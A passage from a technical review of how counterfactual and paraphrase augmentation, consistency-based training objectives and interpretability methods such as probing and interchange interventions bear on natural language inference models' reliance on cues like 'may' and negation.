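Training on examples with replaced or inserted words helped with edits of the same type but lowered accuracy on the other types of edit shown. Training on examples with whole phrases replaced, the broadest type of edit, transferred better. When Joshi and He mixed in more types of edit while keeping the number of pairs at 1,400, accuracy on MNLI rose. Edited data beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 pairs, presumably because workers kept making the same few types of edit.

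The edits also strengthened an old artefact, the link between negation and contradiction. Among hypotheses with a negation, the share of contradictions went up, probably because workers often inserted "no" to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs that have a negation in the hypothesis but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with edits and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

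Results on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, were less discouraging. Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edited ones. Training on edits that replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit they tested, raising it from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed quantifiers. Training on edits to negation had mixed effects. Most of the training examples were still ordinary ones, which may have kept the model using features that the edits didn't change.

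Larger edits also add variety. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite more of each text while reversing its sentiment. Training with these looser rewrites improved classifiers on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings helped more than training with human edits.

### Edits written by language models

Language models have since made counterfactual edits easier to produce, but the instructions given to them can leave gaps too. Román Jaimes selected SNLI pairs with phrases that gave the label away, such as "nobody is", and had GPT-5 mini edit the premise to fit a new label. Two models checked each result. The hypothesis stayed the same, so "nobody is" went with contradiction half the time instead of always. ELECTRA-Small's joint accuracy, the share of cases in which it labeled both the original pair and its edited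 version correctly, rose from 63.5% to 81.0% on test pairs made in the same way.

The procedure turned contradictions into entailments, entailments into contradictions, and neutral pairs into one or the other, so it never produced a neutral pair. A phrase that had appeared only in contradictions, such as "nobody is", still never appeared with the label neutral in these pairs, and a model could use it to rule that label out.

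Training on these pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Román Jaimes attributed this to forgetting, but the different mix of labels may have contributed, since only a sixth of the new training pairs were neutral. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, freshly drawn for each pass, limited the drop to one point without reducing joint accuracy.

*SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also swapped only entailments and contradictions. It added contrastive training, which moves the model's representation of a pair towards that of a copy with unimportant words masked and away from that of the edited version. RoBERTa-large improved from 69.9% to 80.9% on Kaushik and colleagues' edited test pairs, but gained less than one point on the MNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Without contrastive training, both human and generated edits gave lower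 scores on those pairs than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Choosing and generating harder pairs

A developer can also look for better examples in existing data. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, kept the training set at 10,000 SNLI pairs and replaced up to 1,500 of them with pairs chosen or generated in various ways. They tested the models on SNLI and on two groups of other NLI datasets, one harder and one easier. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini are:

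| Training data | Harder datasets | Easier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| SNLI pairs only | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Some pairs the model was unsure about | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Some pairs with three hypotheses joined together | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Some short, simple generated pairs | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| Some long, complex generated pairs | 60.9% | 82.2% |

Fine-tuning on SNLI alone raised accuracy on SNLI from 85.0% to 92.5% but lowered it on both groups of other datasets. Every replacement in the table helped with at least one group, but none restored accuracy on the harder datasets to its level before fine-tuning. Complex generated pairs also helped Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on both groups, but they helped Cohere's Command R only on the easier one.

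Like LIT's edits, the joined hypotheses get their labels from a simple rule. The combination is a contradiction if any of the three hypotheses is one. Otherwise, it is neutral if any is neutral and an entailment if all three are entailments. Unlike LIT's rule for "may", this one produces all three labels, and the model has to use every part of the hypothesis to apply it.

Choosing pairs the model is unsure about is a poor way to find exceptions to a cue. A model that relies on "may" would often be confident in its wrong answers, so this method would miss the pairs that could correct it. Choosing pairs the model gets wrong would find them, but also mislabelled ones. When Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 pairs the model got wrong, they disagreed with 54% of the labels, compared with 24% for the uncertain pairs and 4% for SNLI in general. Training on the pairs it got wrong did not help. Neither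 method can find a kind of pair that is missing from the pool.

### Whether to balance every correlation

Incomplete edits can create new correlations. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing the labels for every feature cannot solve this kind of problem, because too little balancing leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much discards meaningful signal. The paper also questions whether balance is desirable at all.

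To bring the neutral share of the augmented pairs with "may" in the premise down from about 90% to a third, a developer would have to add some 26,000 entailments and contradictions with "may". If most of these used a side remark with "who", "who" would become a sign that the answer is not neutral, and the developer would have to balance that too. If the developer went on to balance longer and longer combinations of words, this would eventually remove the real link between the label neutral and a "may" that applies to the main claim.

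Joshi and He's linear model supports this argument, since the cancellation that removed the spurious feature also removed a useful one. A limited search found no direct reply to the paper, but other work suggests two possible replies. First, the standard in *Competency Problems* applies only to single features, so a dataset can meet it and still let combinations of words determine the label, as they do in language. Second, developers may not need balance at all. Warstadt and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base stopped relying on a surface cue when 1% or fewer of the examples contradicted it, and Román Jaimes limited the loss on SNLI to one point by keeping ordinary data in the training set. Both results favour adding enough exceptions to a known cue and leaving the rest of the data unchanged.

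### Teaching an inference or supplying its conclusions

Added examples can also contain the answers to test questions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) had a model draw inferences from its own training data and then trained it on those inferences. They mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with made-up facts that the model could not have known from pretraining.

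One dataset came from earlier work on the "reversal curse", the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail to infer "B is A". It describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, who directed the film "A Journey Through Time". The training examples always gave the name before the description for some celebrities, and gave both orders, in separate examples, for others. The test supplied the description of a celebrity from the name-first group and compared the model's probability for the right name with its probabilities for three wrong ones.

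After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy was close to zero, below the 25% that guessing would give. The model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, whatever the description was. It had evidently learned which names tend to appear in that position. A model without this fine-tuning got nearly every reversal right when Lampinen and colleagues put the whole dataset in its prompt.

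They used this ability to generate more training data. In one prompt, they told the model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and gave examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they gave it the full dataset and told it to generate everything that followed from one document combined with the rest. After fine-tuning on the original data and these inferences, the model was about as accurate on the celebrities as it had been with the dataset in its prompt.

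They found smaller differences on other tests:

- In syllogisms with invented words, the model had to infer "All troff are yomp" from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Ordinary fine-tuning beat chance, perhaps because associating the words is enough for some forms. Having the data in the prompt worked much better, and training on the added inferences improved the results further.
- A larger dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for real relations. Ordinary fine-tuning was above chance here even on reversals, possibly because related facts pointed to the answer. Added inferences helped considerably with reversals and syllogisms.
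- For some categories in that dataset, the training data gave only the broader category to which they belonged. The model then had to infer their properties. This remained difficult, and putting the data in the prompt hardly helped.

The gains on reversals show mainly that the model can reproduce conclusions once they are in its training data. If the model has already generated the reversed sentence for each celebrity, the test covers content from that training data, perhaps in different words. Lampinen and colleagues similarly describe the method as making hidden information in the data explicit.

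The celebrity dataset also provides evidence that supplying conclusions does not teach the inference. Ordinary fine-tuning already included both orders for one group of celebrities, and the model did not extend the reversal to the other group. A more direct test would add generated inferences for half of the facts and ask the model about the other half. The weak results on held-out categories fit the same explanation, because a model that can hardly draw an inference when the facts are in its context has few correct conclusions to add.

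A preliminary experiment came closer to teaching a procedure. The model had to transform mathematical expressions by invented rules, and some training answers began by identifying the type of expression. With eight training examples, identifying the type first improved the model's answers on new combinations of expressions. Identifying it after the answer did not give the same benefit, so the gain may have come from the model working through the problem at test time.

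For a fixed list of facts, a developer might only need to write out the conclusions. But sentences containing "may" cannot all be listed, so a model has to infer what follows from ones it has not seen.

### When a training set leaves out the exceptions

Abouzahra (2026), in *Learning When to Withdraw*, studied the effect of missing exceptions on a model acting as an agent. In a simulated purchasing system, the model had to suspend a planned action when an event removed the action's justification, and leave other actions alone. If an action had two justifications and either was sufficient, it was supposed to continue as long as one remained. Every prompt stated this rule and gave an example.

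Abouzahra fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on two sets of scenarios. The original set had no cases where one justification for an action failed but another still held, and the model trained on it wrongly suspended the action in 26 of 34 such cases. Three versions trained on an enriched set that included these cases made at most one such mistake each. A model could have fitted the original set by suspending an action whenever one of its justifications failed, just as a model can fit LIT's added pairs by answering "neutral" to every pair containing "may".

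The comparison is limited because Abouzahra trained each version only once and the enriched set differed from the original in several other ways. Still, two earlier models trained on the original kind of data made the same mistake on 15 and 16 of 34 actions, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Abouzahra also tested a rule about prohibited combinations of actions, which appeared in neither training set. Without the extra fine-tuning, the model applied the rule correctly in 20 of 40 cases. The four fine-tuned versions did so in between 0 and 9 cases, even though their overall accuracy was much higher. Part of this gap may come from running the models at different numerical precisions.

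Abouzahra recommends training on matched cases that look alike but need opposite treatment. The enriched set already did this for one rule. Some permissions were supposed to lapse when the permission above them was revoked, while others were independent of it, and the generator chose between the two types with equal probability. On one set of new scenarios, the enriched versions correctly suspended 26 to 41 of the 55 dependent actions, compared with 13 for the original version. But they correctly kept only 6 to 9 of the 18 independent ones, compared with 12. They suspended more actions in general, without reliably learning to tell the two types of permission apart.

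## Consistency when the wording changes

Abouzahra's matched cases look alike but need opposite treatment. A model can also be tested on sentences that differ in wording but not in meaning, such as "Alice is driving a car" and "It is Alice who is driving a car". If the model has learned what a construction means, it should give the same answer to both.

### Two ways to measure consistency

Label-match consistency is the share of original and edited pairs to which a model gives the same label, right or wrong. Joint accuracy is the share on which the model is right both times. Let f(x) be the model's label for an original pair and f(x′) its label for the edited version, with y and y′ as the correct labels. Over N such pairs,

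label match = (number with f(x) = f(x′)) / N

joint accuracy = (number with f(x) = y and f(x′) = y′) / N

Label match makes sense only for edits that preserve the label. When an edit changes the label, a model that gives the same answer twice must be wrong at least once. Even for label-preserving edits, a high label match doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that answers "neutral" to everything scores 100%. That model's joint accuracy would be about a third on the clefts and zero on LIT's "may" pairs, whose originals are never neutral.

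However, joint accuracy does not reveal whether a model has learned only a cue. A model that has learned only to associate "may" with the neutral label gets every edited "may" pair right, so its joint accuracy equals its accuracy on the originals, which is over 90% for RoBERTa-large.

A consistency test can reveal the cue only if the rewording removes it. The same model would answer "neutral" when the premise is "Alice may be driving a car" and the hypothesis is "Alice is driving a car", but probably "entailment" when the premise becomes "It is possible that Alice is driving a car". LIT has no edit of this kind.

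### What LIT's consistency figures count

Li and colleagues define consistency as label match, but their figures measure something else. On the 221 pairs with a future premise and a past hypothesis, RoBERTa-large was right after augmentation on 207 of the originals and 219 of the edited versions, and its reported consistency was 92.76%, or 205 pairs. The edit changes the correct label from entailment or contradiction to neutral, so the model can have given both versions the same label only if it got at least one wrong. It made 14 mistakes on the originals and 2 on the edited versions, so its labels matched on at most 16 pairs, or 7%.

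Joint accuracy fits this case but not all the others. In one test on SNLI, RoBERTa-large without the added data got all 37 edited examples wrong, so its joint accuracy was zero. Its reported consistency was 5.41%, or two of the 37 pairs of original and edited examples, and it also got two of the originals wrong. The reported figure therefore seems to count pairs in which the model got both versions right or both wrong.

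On that reading, one can recover the joint accuracy. If the model was right on O of the N originals and E of the edited versions, and C pairs count as consistent, then

number wrong both times = (C + N − O − E) / 2

and the remaining consistent pairs are the ones it got right both times. For the 221 pairs, the number wrong both times is (205 + 221 − 207 − 219) / 2 = 0, so all 205 were right both times. These are the counts for RoBERTa-large on MNLI's matched genres, with totals that fit the published percentages:

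| Edit | Added data | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Both wrong | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future premise, past hypothesis (221 pairs) | no | 206 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 4.98% |
| | yes | 207 | 219 | 205 | 0 | 92.76% |
| "may" in the premise (1,011) | no | 919 | 153 | 82 | 21 | 10.19% |
| | yes | 932 | 1,002 | 924 | 1 | 91.49% |
| It-cleft in both sentences (971) | no | 892 | 827 | 816 | 68 | 91.04% |
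| | yes | 892 | 872 | 858 | 65 | 95.06% |
| Passive in both sentences (233) | no | 222 | 212 | 210 | 9 | 93.99% |
| | yes | 221 | 214 | 211 | 9 | 94.42% |

Joint accuracy rose greatly on the label-changing edits, from 4 pairs to 205 for tense. But a model that relied on a tense cue would have scored at least as well. If it got the same 207 originals right and the cue never failed, it would have been right on both versions in all 207 pairs.

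For clefts and passives, the reported figure is close to label match, differing only when a model gives two different wrong labels. Consistency on clefts rose by four points. The gain came from pairs that RoBERTa-large got right in their original form but wrong as clefts, which fell from 76 before augmentation to 34 after. On passives, the rise from 93.99% to 94.42% is a difference of one pair.

The other models show much the same pattern. Across four models and three test sets, consistency rose in all 12 comparisons for clefts and in 10 of 12 for passives. BERT-base fell from 88.41% to 87.55% on the matched passives, but this was because its answers improved. It got 190 pairs right both times before and after, while the number it got wrong both times dropped by two. BERT-large fell from 92.84% to 90.83% on the mismatched passives, and the number of pairs it got right both times dropped from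 300 to 292 out of 349. With one training run per model, a difference of eight pairs could be chance.

### Why the added data help only in part

Li and colleagues concluded that augmentation alone may not be enough to make models robust. One reason is that the loss scores each training pair separately and does not compare the model's answers to an original and its edited version. A model can therefore fit both versions of every training pair and still treat the two versions of a new pair differently.

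Mistakes on the original pairs also carry over to the reworded ones. After fine-tuning on augmented data, RoBERTa-large got 79 pairs wrong in their original form, and it got 65 of those wrong again as clefts. These errors probably come from difficult vocabulary or facts about the world, which an edit to the grammar doesn't teach. The repeated errors raise consistency but limit joint accuracy.

The third reason is that LIT trains on two label-preserving edits, passives and it-clefts, and English has many other ways to reword a sentence. RoBERTa also had more to learn about it-clefts than about passives. In the part of MNLI that LIT could analyse, 7.27% of the sentences were already passive and only 0.227% were it-clefts, so RoBERTa had seen far more passives with NLI labels before augmentation. LIT also added about four times as many clefts as passives.

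Finally, some of LIT's labels are wrong, even for edits meant to preserve the label. A model that learns from these labels will give a reworded pair the original pair's label even where the rewording has damaged the meaning.

### Training that penalises disagreement

A developer can add the missing comparison to the loss. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL), a method from 2024, trains on two wordings of each example at once and penalises any difference between the model's output probabilities:

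L = λ₁ L(original) + λ₂ L(reworded) + λ₃ JSD(P, Q)

P and Q are the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs under the two wordings, and the λs set the weight of each term. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from their average M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

The penalty is zero when P and Q are identical. A model that always gave the same answer would incur no penalty, so its accuracy depends on the other two terms. The penalty suits only edits that preserve the label. If a developer applied it to a "may" pair and its original, the penalty would reward the model for ignoring "may".

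Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested whether the penalty is worth the trouble. They trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others from kinds of task absent from training, including five NLI sets. People had written several prompt templates for each dataset. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared PPCL with CoIN, a method that pulls together the internal representations of equivalent prompts, and with simply training on varied wordings. The scores measure overlap between the model's output and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the average over all wordings, then the score on the worst wording:

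| Training | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording per dataset | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Varied wordings, one per training batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| Varied wordings with PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| Varied wordings with CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

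Varied wordings helped the small models a lot, and the more elaborate methods rarely added any further benefit. A gap of 40 to 57% remained between the best and worst wordings with every method.

The penalty made the model more consistent across wordings on the tasks it was trained on, but this did not carry over to the held-out tasks. For Llama 3.2 1B, the divergence between wordings on new examples of the training tasks was 0.109 after training on one wording, 0.026 to 0.033 after training on varied wordings, and 0.024 with the penalty. On the held-out tasks, it was 0.088 with the penalty, higher than the 0.070 for the model trained on one wording. The one-wording model had the lowest divergence on the held-out tasks but also the lowest average score, which again shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate.

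These results depend somewhat on the scoring. When Sadrieh and Štefánik instead scored a model by which permitted answer it assigned the highest probability, PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B, with 58.7% on average and 48.7% on the worst wording. Randomly mixed wordings without the penalty gave 56.4% and 45.6%.

The added terms have drawbacks. PPCL needs two wordings with the same correct output for every example, and CoIN needed at least three wordings per dataset, so Sadrieh and Štefánik had to leave some datasets out. The weight of the penalty also needs tuning. On Qwen3 0.6B, weights from 0.1 to 10 made little difference, but a weight of 100 cut the average score from 0.509 to 0.353. The experiments together took about 2,800 hours of computing on H200 processors. The least demanding approach, varying the wording and keeping each training batch to one template, was also the most reliable for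 the small models.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, found larger gains without using any correct labels. They gave Qwen2.5-3B each question in 4 to 15 wordings, took the answer it gave to most of them as the label, and trained it to give that answer to all of them. A further term pulled the less confident wordings towards the confident ones. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get the same label. If n_c of the V wordings get label c, this is

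agreement = Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / ( V (V − 1) )

which extends label match to any number of wordings. Averaged over 11 datasets, agreement rose by 11.62 points with the further term and 11.68 without it. An older method that makes pairs of wordings imitate each other, with no majority label, lowered agreement by 0.38 points. As with PPCL, a term that directly targets disagreement added little to ordinary training on a shared label, though it did raise accuracy slightly.

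Their NLI results show that agreement can rise sharply with little improvement in F1. On the first round of ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset collected in three rounds, agreement rose from 52.3% to 78.9% and F1 from 39.2 to 58.4. On the third round, agreement rose from 52.8% to 68.7%, but F1 only rose from 31.0 to 35.8, which is close to what guessing among three labels would give. The model answered more consistently, but its answers were mostly wrong, which is a risk of using its own majority answer as the label. Hejabi and colleagues warn that a model that always predicts the same label would also show high agreement, and they report F1 for that reason.

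The gains extended beyond the training data. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by 7.5 points on average. On four NLI datasets, it also rose for wordings they had kept out of training. Some combinations paired closely related datasets, such as two rounds of ANLI, whereas Sadrieh and Štefánik tested only on new kinds of task. This may explain part of the difference between their results.

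Results from other settings are mixed too. *reWordBench* (2025) studies reward models, which score the answers of other models, and adds a penalty for giving a paraphrased answer a different score:

α ( RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ) )²

Here y is the answer, ỹ its paraphrase and α the weight. Training on paraphrases alone also made the reward models more robust to other kinds of edit. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), by contrast, a consistency penalty did not make a small classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants more consistent. Consistency went from 89.4% to 89.0% on one dataset and from 66.5% to 58.8% on another, where accuracy was only about 22%. The variants came from swapping, deleting and repeating words, so some may no longer have meant the same thing.

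### Paraphrases before and after fine-tuning

Free paraphrases vary more than LIT's two constructions. PaRTE, an early test of this kind for NLI, used paraphrased sentences from entailment pairs. According to *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), pre-BERT models changed 15 to 17% of their answers, and BERT-type models changed some, but fewer. PaRTE had no check that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, so a changed answer was not always a mistake.

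Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured consistency before and after fine-tuning aimed at it. Two commercial models paraphrased multiple-choice questions, which gave three versions of each. Choi then trained three small models to restate a question, paraphrase it and check that their answer stayed the same before committing to it. For each question, Choi computed a model's accuracy on every version, over eight orderings of the options, and took the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is

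XParaCon = −log₂ (average standard deviation)

so a higher score means more consistency. Converted back into percentage points, where lower is better, the results are:

| Model and subject | Accuracy before | after | Spread between wordings before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
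| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In four of the six rows, the model became both more accurate and more consistent. In the other two, Llama became more consistent at mathematics but less accurate, and Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. A model that fails every version of a question has no spread, so a small spread can accompany low accuracy. Before training, Mistral had a much smaller spread in mathematics than Llama, although it was right less than half as often.

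Llama's improvement probably looks larger than it is. Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had answered one or two of the three versions perfectly and failed at least once on the others. Because Choi selected questions that the model answered inconsistently, almost any change to the model would tend to make its answers to them more consistent.

Scores also depend on how many wordings a test includes. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the share of questions that models answered the same way across all wordings fell with each added paraphrase, up to five. Adding a paraphrase can't raise this share, but the steady decline means that a test with only one rewording, like LIT's, misses some of the inconsistency. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a stricter measure that extends joint accuracy to multiple paraphrases. After a check that the paraphrases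 keep the question's meaning, a question counts as correct only if the model answers all of them correctly.

### The same question about probability in different words

The July 2026 probability benchmark by Hasan and colleagues varies the wording of questions and scores each model by the lower of its accuracies on yes-questions and no-questions, so a constant answer cannot inflate the score. The smallest Qwen3 model answered 54.8% of all questions correctly but scored 0.095 because it said yes to nearly everything. It would look very consistent across rewordings that keep the answer the same. Even the best of the nine models that beat chance, Gemma 4 31B, scored only 0.675, where guessing would give about 0.5.

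Hasan and colleagues asked each question in several forms. Accuracy pooled over all the models varied only from 67.6% to 71.4% across the five affirmative forms, which included "Is it true that" and "Does it follow that". Negation had a much larger effect. Accuracy averaged 52.3% when the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", and 33.6% when it began "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". This gap was wider for Gemma 4 12B (77.6% and 13.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (78.5% and 17.5%).

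These gaps overstate the inconsistency because, as Hasan and colleagues point out, the wordings with "not" are ambiguous. "Is it not correct that Savir might be at the party?" can be a request for agreement, in which case "yes" means that he might be. The answers fit this reading. Gemma 4 12B answered "yes" to 75.6% of the questions with "not" and to 9.9% of those with "incorrect" or "invalid". Many people would presumably read the questions with "not" the same way.

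Another comparison involves no negation. "Probably A" and "probably B" do not together imply that A and B are probably both true. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time when A and B were about two people coming to the same party, but only 4% of the time when they were about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96.5% to 56.5%, and the average difference over all the models was 12.8 points. The content may be partly responsible here too. Someone who gives a presentation at an event also attends it, so the conclusion is hard to deny in that example, even though the form of the argument is invalid.

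A test of a model fine-tuned on LIT's pairs could borrow the design while avoiding both problems. Its items would express possibility with "may", "perhaps" and "it is possible that", without negating the question, and half of them would have a correct label other than neutral. The score for each wording would be the lower of the model's accuracies on the neutral and non-neutral items. A model that had only linked "may" to neutral would then get a low score for every wording, because it would do badly on the non-neutral items with "may" and on the neutral items without it.

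## Evidence from inside the model

Two models can give the same answer to every question in a test but reach it differently. Suppose a question asks whether "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers". One model might work out that "flowers" is the more specific word, then reverse the direction of the inference because of "not". Another might have memorized one answer for this pair of nouns with "not" and another for the pair without it. Rewording the rest of the sentence would not show which method a model used. Testing new nouns might, but a test can include only a limited number of them.

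### Behaviour and representation

A model can behave systematically without having systematic representations, which are internal states that stand for the parts of a sentence and play the same role wherever those parts occur. Vegner and colleagues cite an example from outside language, a model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It was excellent at predicting the next turn but had learned nonexistent connections between roads. When researchers forced it off its chosen route, far fewer of its routes were valid.

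Conversely, a model may represent what it needs and still fail because another part of it interferes, much as a distracted child may not look for a hidden toy they know is there. Looking inside the model can help distinguish these cases.

### Probing

A model such as BERT represents each word as a vector of numbers, called activations, and revises that vector in every layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a feature from these activations, such as whether the sentence contains a negation, without changing the model. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations encode the feature. The description lengths used to measure extractability also come from probes.

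A powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading an answer that is already there. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two:

selectivity = accuracy on the real feature − accuracy on the random labels

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in a model, not that the model uses it. Vegner and colleagues cite work in which probes recovered features unrelated to the model's task. In another experiment, a probe could read the hidden variables behind a task from a model's activations, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar problems, which it failed to solve. Likewise, the finding that RoBERTa's vectors separate permission from possibility does not show that RoBERTa uses the distinction.

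### Copying a state from one input to another

An interchange intervention tests whether a model uses the information it encodes. A researcher runs the model on one input and copies part of its internal state into a run on another input. If the copied state represents a variable in a rule, the model's answer should change as the rule predicts when that variable takes its value from the first input.

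Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used this method on BERT. Their rule finds the relation between the two words that differ, then reverses it if the sentences contain "not". They illustrated a swap with the word pairs "pugs" and "dogs", and "trees" and "elms". With sentences filled in, it works like this:

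1. BERT reads "The man is painting pugs" and "The man is painting dogs". Pugs are dogs, so the answer is entailment. The researcher records the vector for "dogs" in the third layer.
2. BERT reads "The man is not painting trees" and "The man is not painting elms". Elms are trees, so this is also an entailment.
3. The researcher runs the second pair again and replaces the vector for "elms" in the third layer with the recorded one. The later layers continue from there.

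If the vector stands for the relation between the words, BERT should now treat the second word as the more general one. The sentences still contain "not", which reverses the relation, so the answer should become neutral. If the vector instead stands for the final answer, the output should stay the same, because both pairs were entailments.

For two inputs i and j, the test is whether

model(i, with the state from j) = rule(i, with the relation from j)

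Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that satisfy this equation. It can be lower than ordinary accuracy. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that computes "p and q" correctly for all four combinations of true and false, but matches the rule in only 81.25% of swaps.

### BERT on nouns and "not"

To test BERT, Geiger and colleagues built a dataset called MoNLI. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. Each pair appears in both orders, so half of the items are entailments and half are neutral. Of the 2,678 items, 1,202 contain a "not" that reverses the inference. Unlike "may" in LIT's added pairs, "not" does not predict the label.

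BERT fine-tuned on SNLI scored 94.4% on items without negation and 2.2% on items with it, so it evidently ignored "not", much as RoBERTa had ignored "may". Adding MNLI to the training data hardly changed this, although MNLI has about 18,000 pairs with negation in both sentences.

Geiger and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT on negated items and tested it on others with different nouns. The training nouns included "person", "instrument" and "tree", while most of the 200 held-out items involved "dog" or "building". BERT scored 90.0% on the held-out items, and its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.8% to 90.5%. It could not have memorized the answers for the new nouns from the negated items in its training data.

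This is better evidence than LIT's 99%, but two details weaken it. A much simpler model that ignores word order scored 95.5% on the same held-out items, although its accuracy on SNLI fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. Also, all the added items contained "not", so a model could answer them correctly by always reversing the relation between the nouns, without checking for "not". This shortcut would fail on items without negation, but the results table doesn't give a score for those after fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues called the behavioural evidence weak, which is why they looked inside the model.

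They considered 36 places in BERT: the two nouns and a marker at the start of the input, in each of 12 layers. Probes could detect the relation between the nouns almost everywhere, so they gave little evidence of where BERT uses it. For the interventions, they chose the most promising place, the hypothesis noun in the third layer, and tried swaps between every pair of items, about 7 million in total. They then searched for groups of items in which every swap matched the rule.

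The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 items. If each pair had an even chance of matching, the expected number of groups of size k among n items would be

C(n, k) × 2^(−k(k−1)/2)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For groups of more than 20, this is below 10⁻⁸, so chance does not explain the result.

Swapping a state between items with the same relation should not change the answer, so a state that BERT ignored would pass every such test. Geiger and colleagues therefore required each group to include both relations. A later paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), focused on swaps that change the output.

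The four groups cover only 245 items, or 9% of MoNLI, and the largest involves 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific nouns. Geiger and colleagues concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation". The evidence supports a reusable state for some families of nouns, but not yet for nouns in general. The researchers fully searched only one place in the model, with a method that can miss larger groups, so the state could cover more nouns than they found.

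### A relation that was really two words

A model can spread one variable across many numbers that also hold other information, so copying a whole vector copies that information too. To address this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learned a rotation of the vector without changing the model's weights. After the rotation, one block of numbers should stand for the relation between the nouns and another for negation, and the researcher can swap each block separately.

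In the ninth layer of a BERT model fine-tuned on MoNLI, the swaps matched the rule 100% of the time. A second rotation then split the block thought to encode the relation into one part for the premise noun and another for the hypothesis noun, with a match of 97 to 98%. The block therefore held the two nouns, and a later part of the model still had to compare them. That part could use a general procedure or a stored list of pairs, and the perfect match does not show which.

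The same team also studied a small network that judged whether the objects in two pairs were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. When they tried to extract an object's identity from the variable thought to encode equality, the match was only about 51%, close to chance, so the network seems to have represented equality itself.

### How recent models process negation

Yoon and colleagues also examined why models often give the same answer to a question and its negation. Among questions the models had answered correctly without negation, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer to the negated version 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If they were using their knowledge to work out which answer to exclude, higher confidence should have made repetition less common.

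Yoon and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They looked at its attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position, and at its neurons, the individual units in the layers between them. When Gemma successfully changes its answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", three things happen:

- Some heads put less weight on "Spain", which makes "Madrid" less likely.
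- Other heads put more weight on "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons raise the probability of particular cities, such as Paris.

Restoring these components to the states they have without negation affected the answer more than restoring random ones did. Subtracting the average change that negation causes at the last word of the prompt brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

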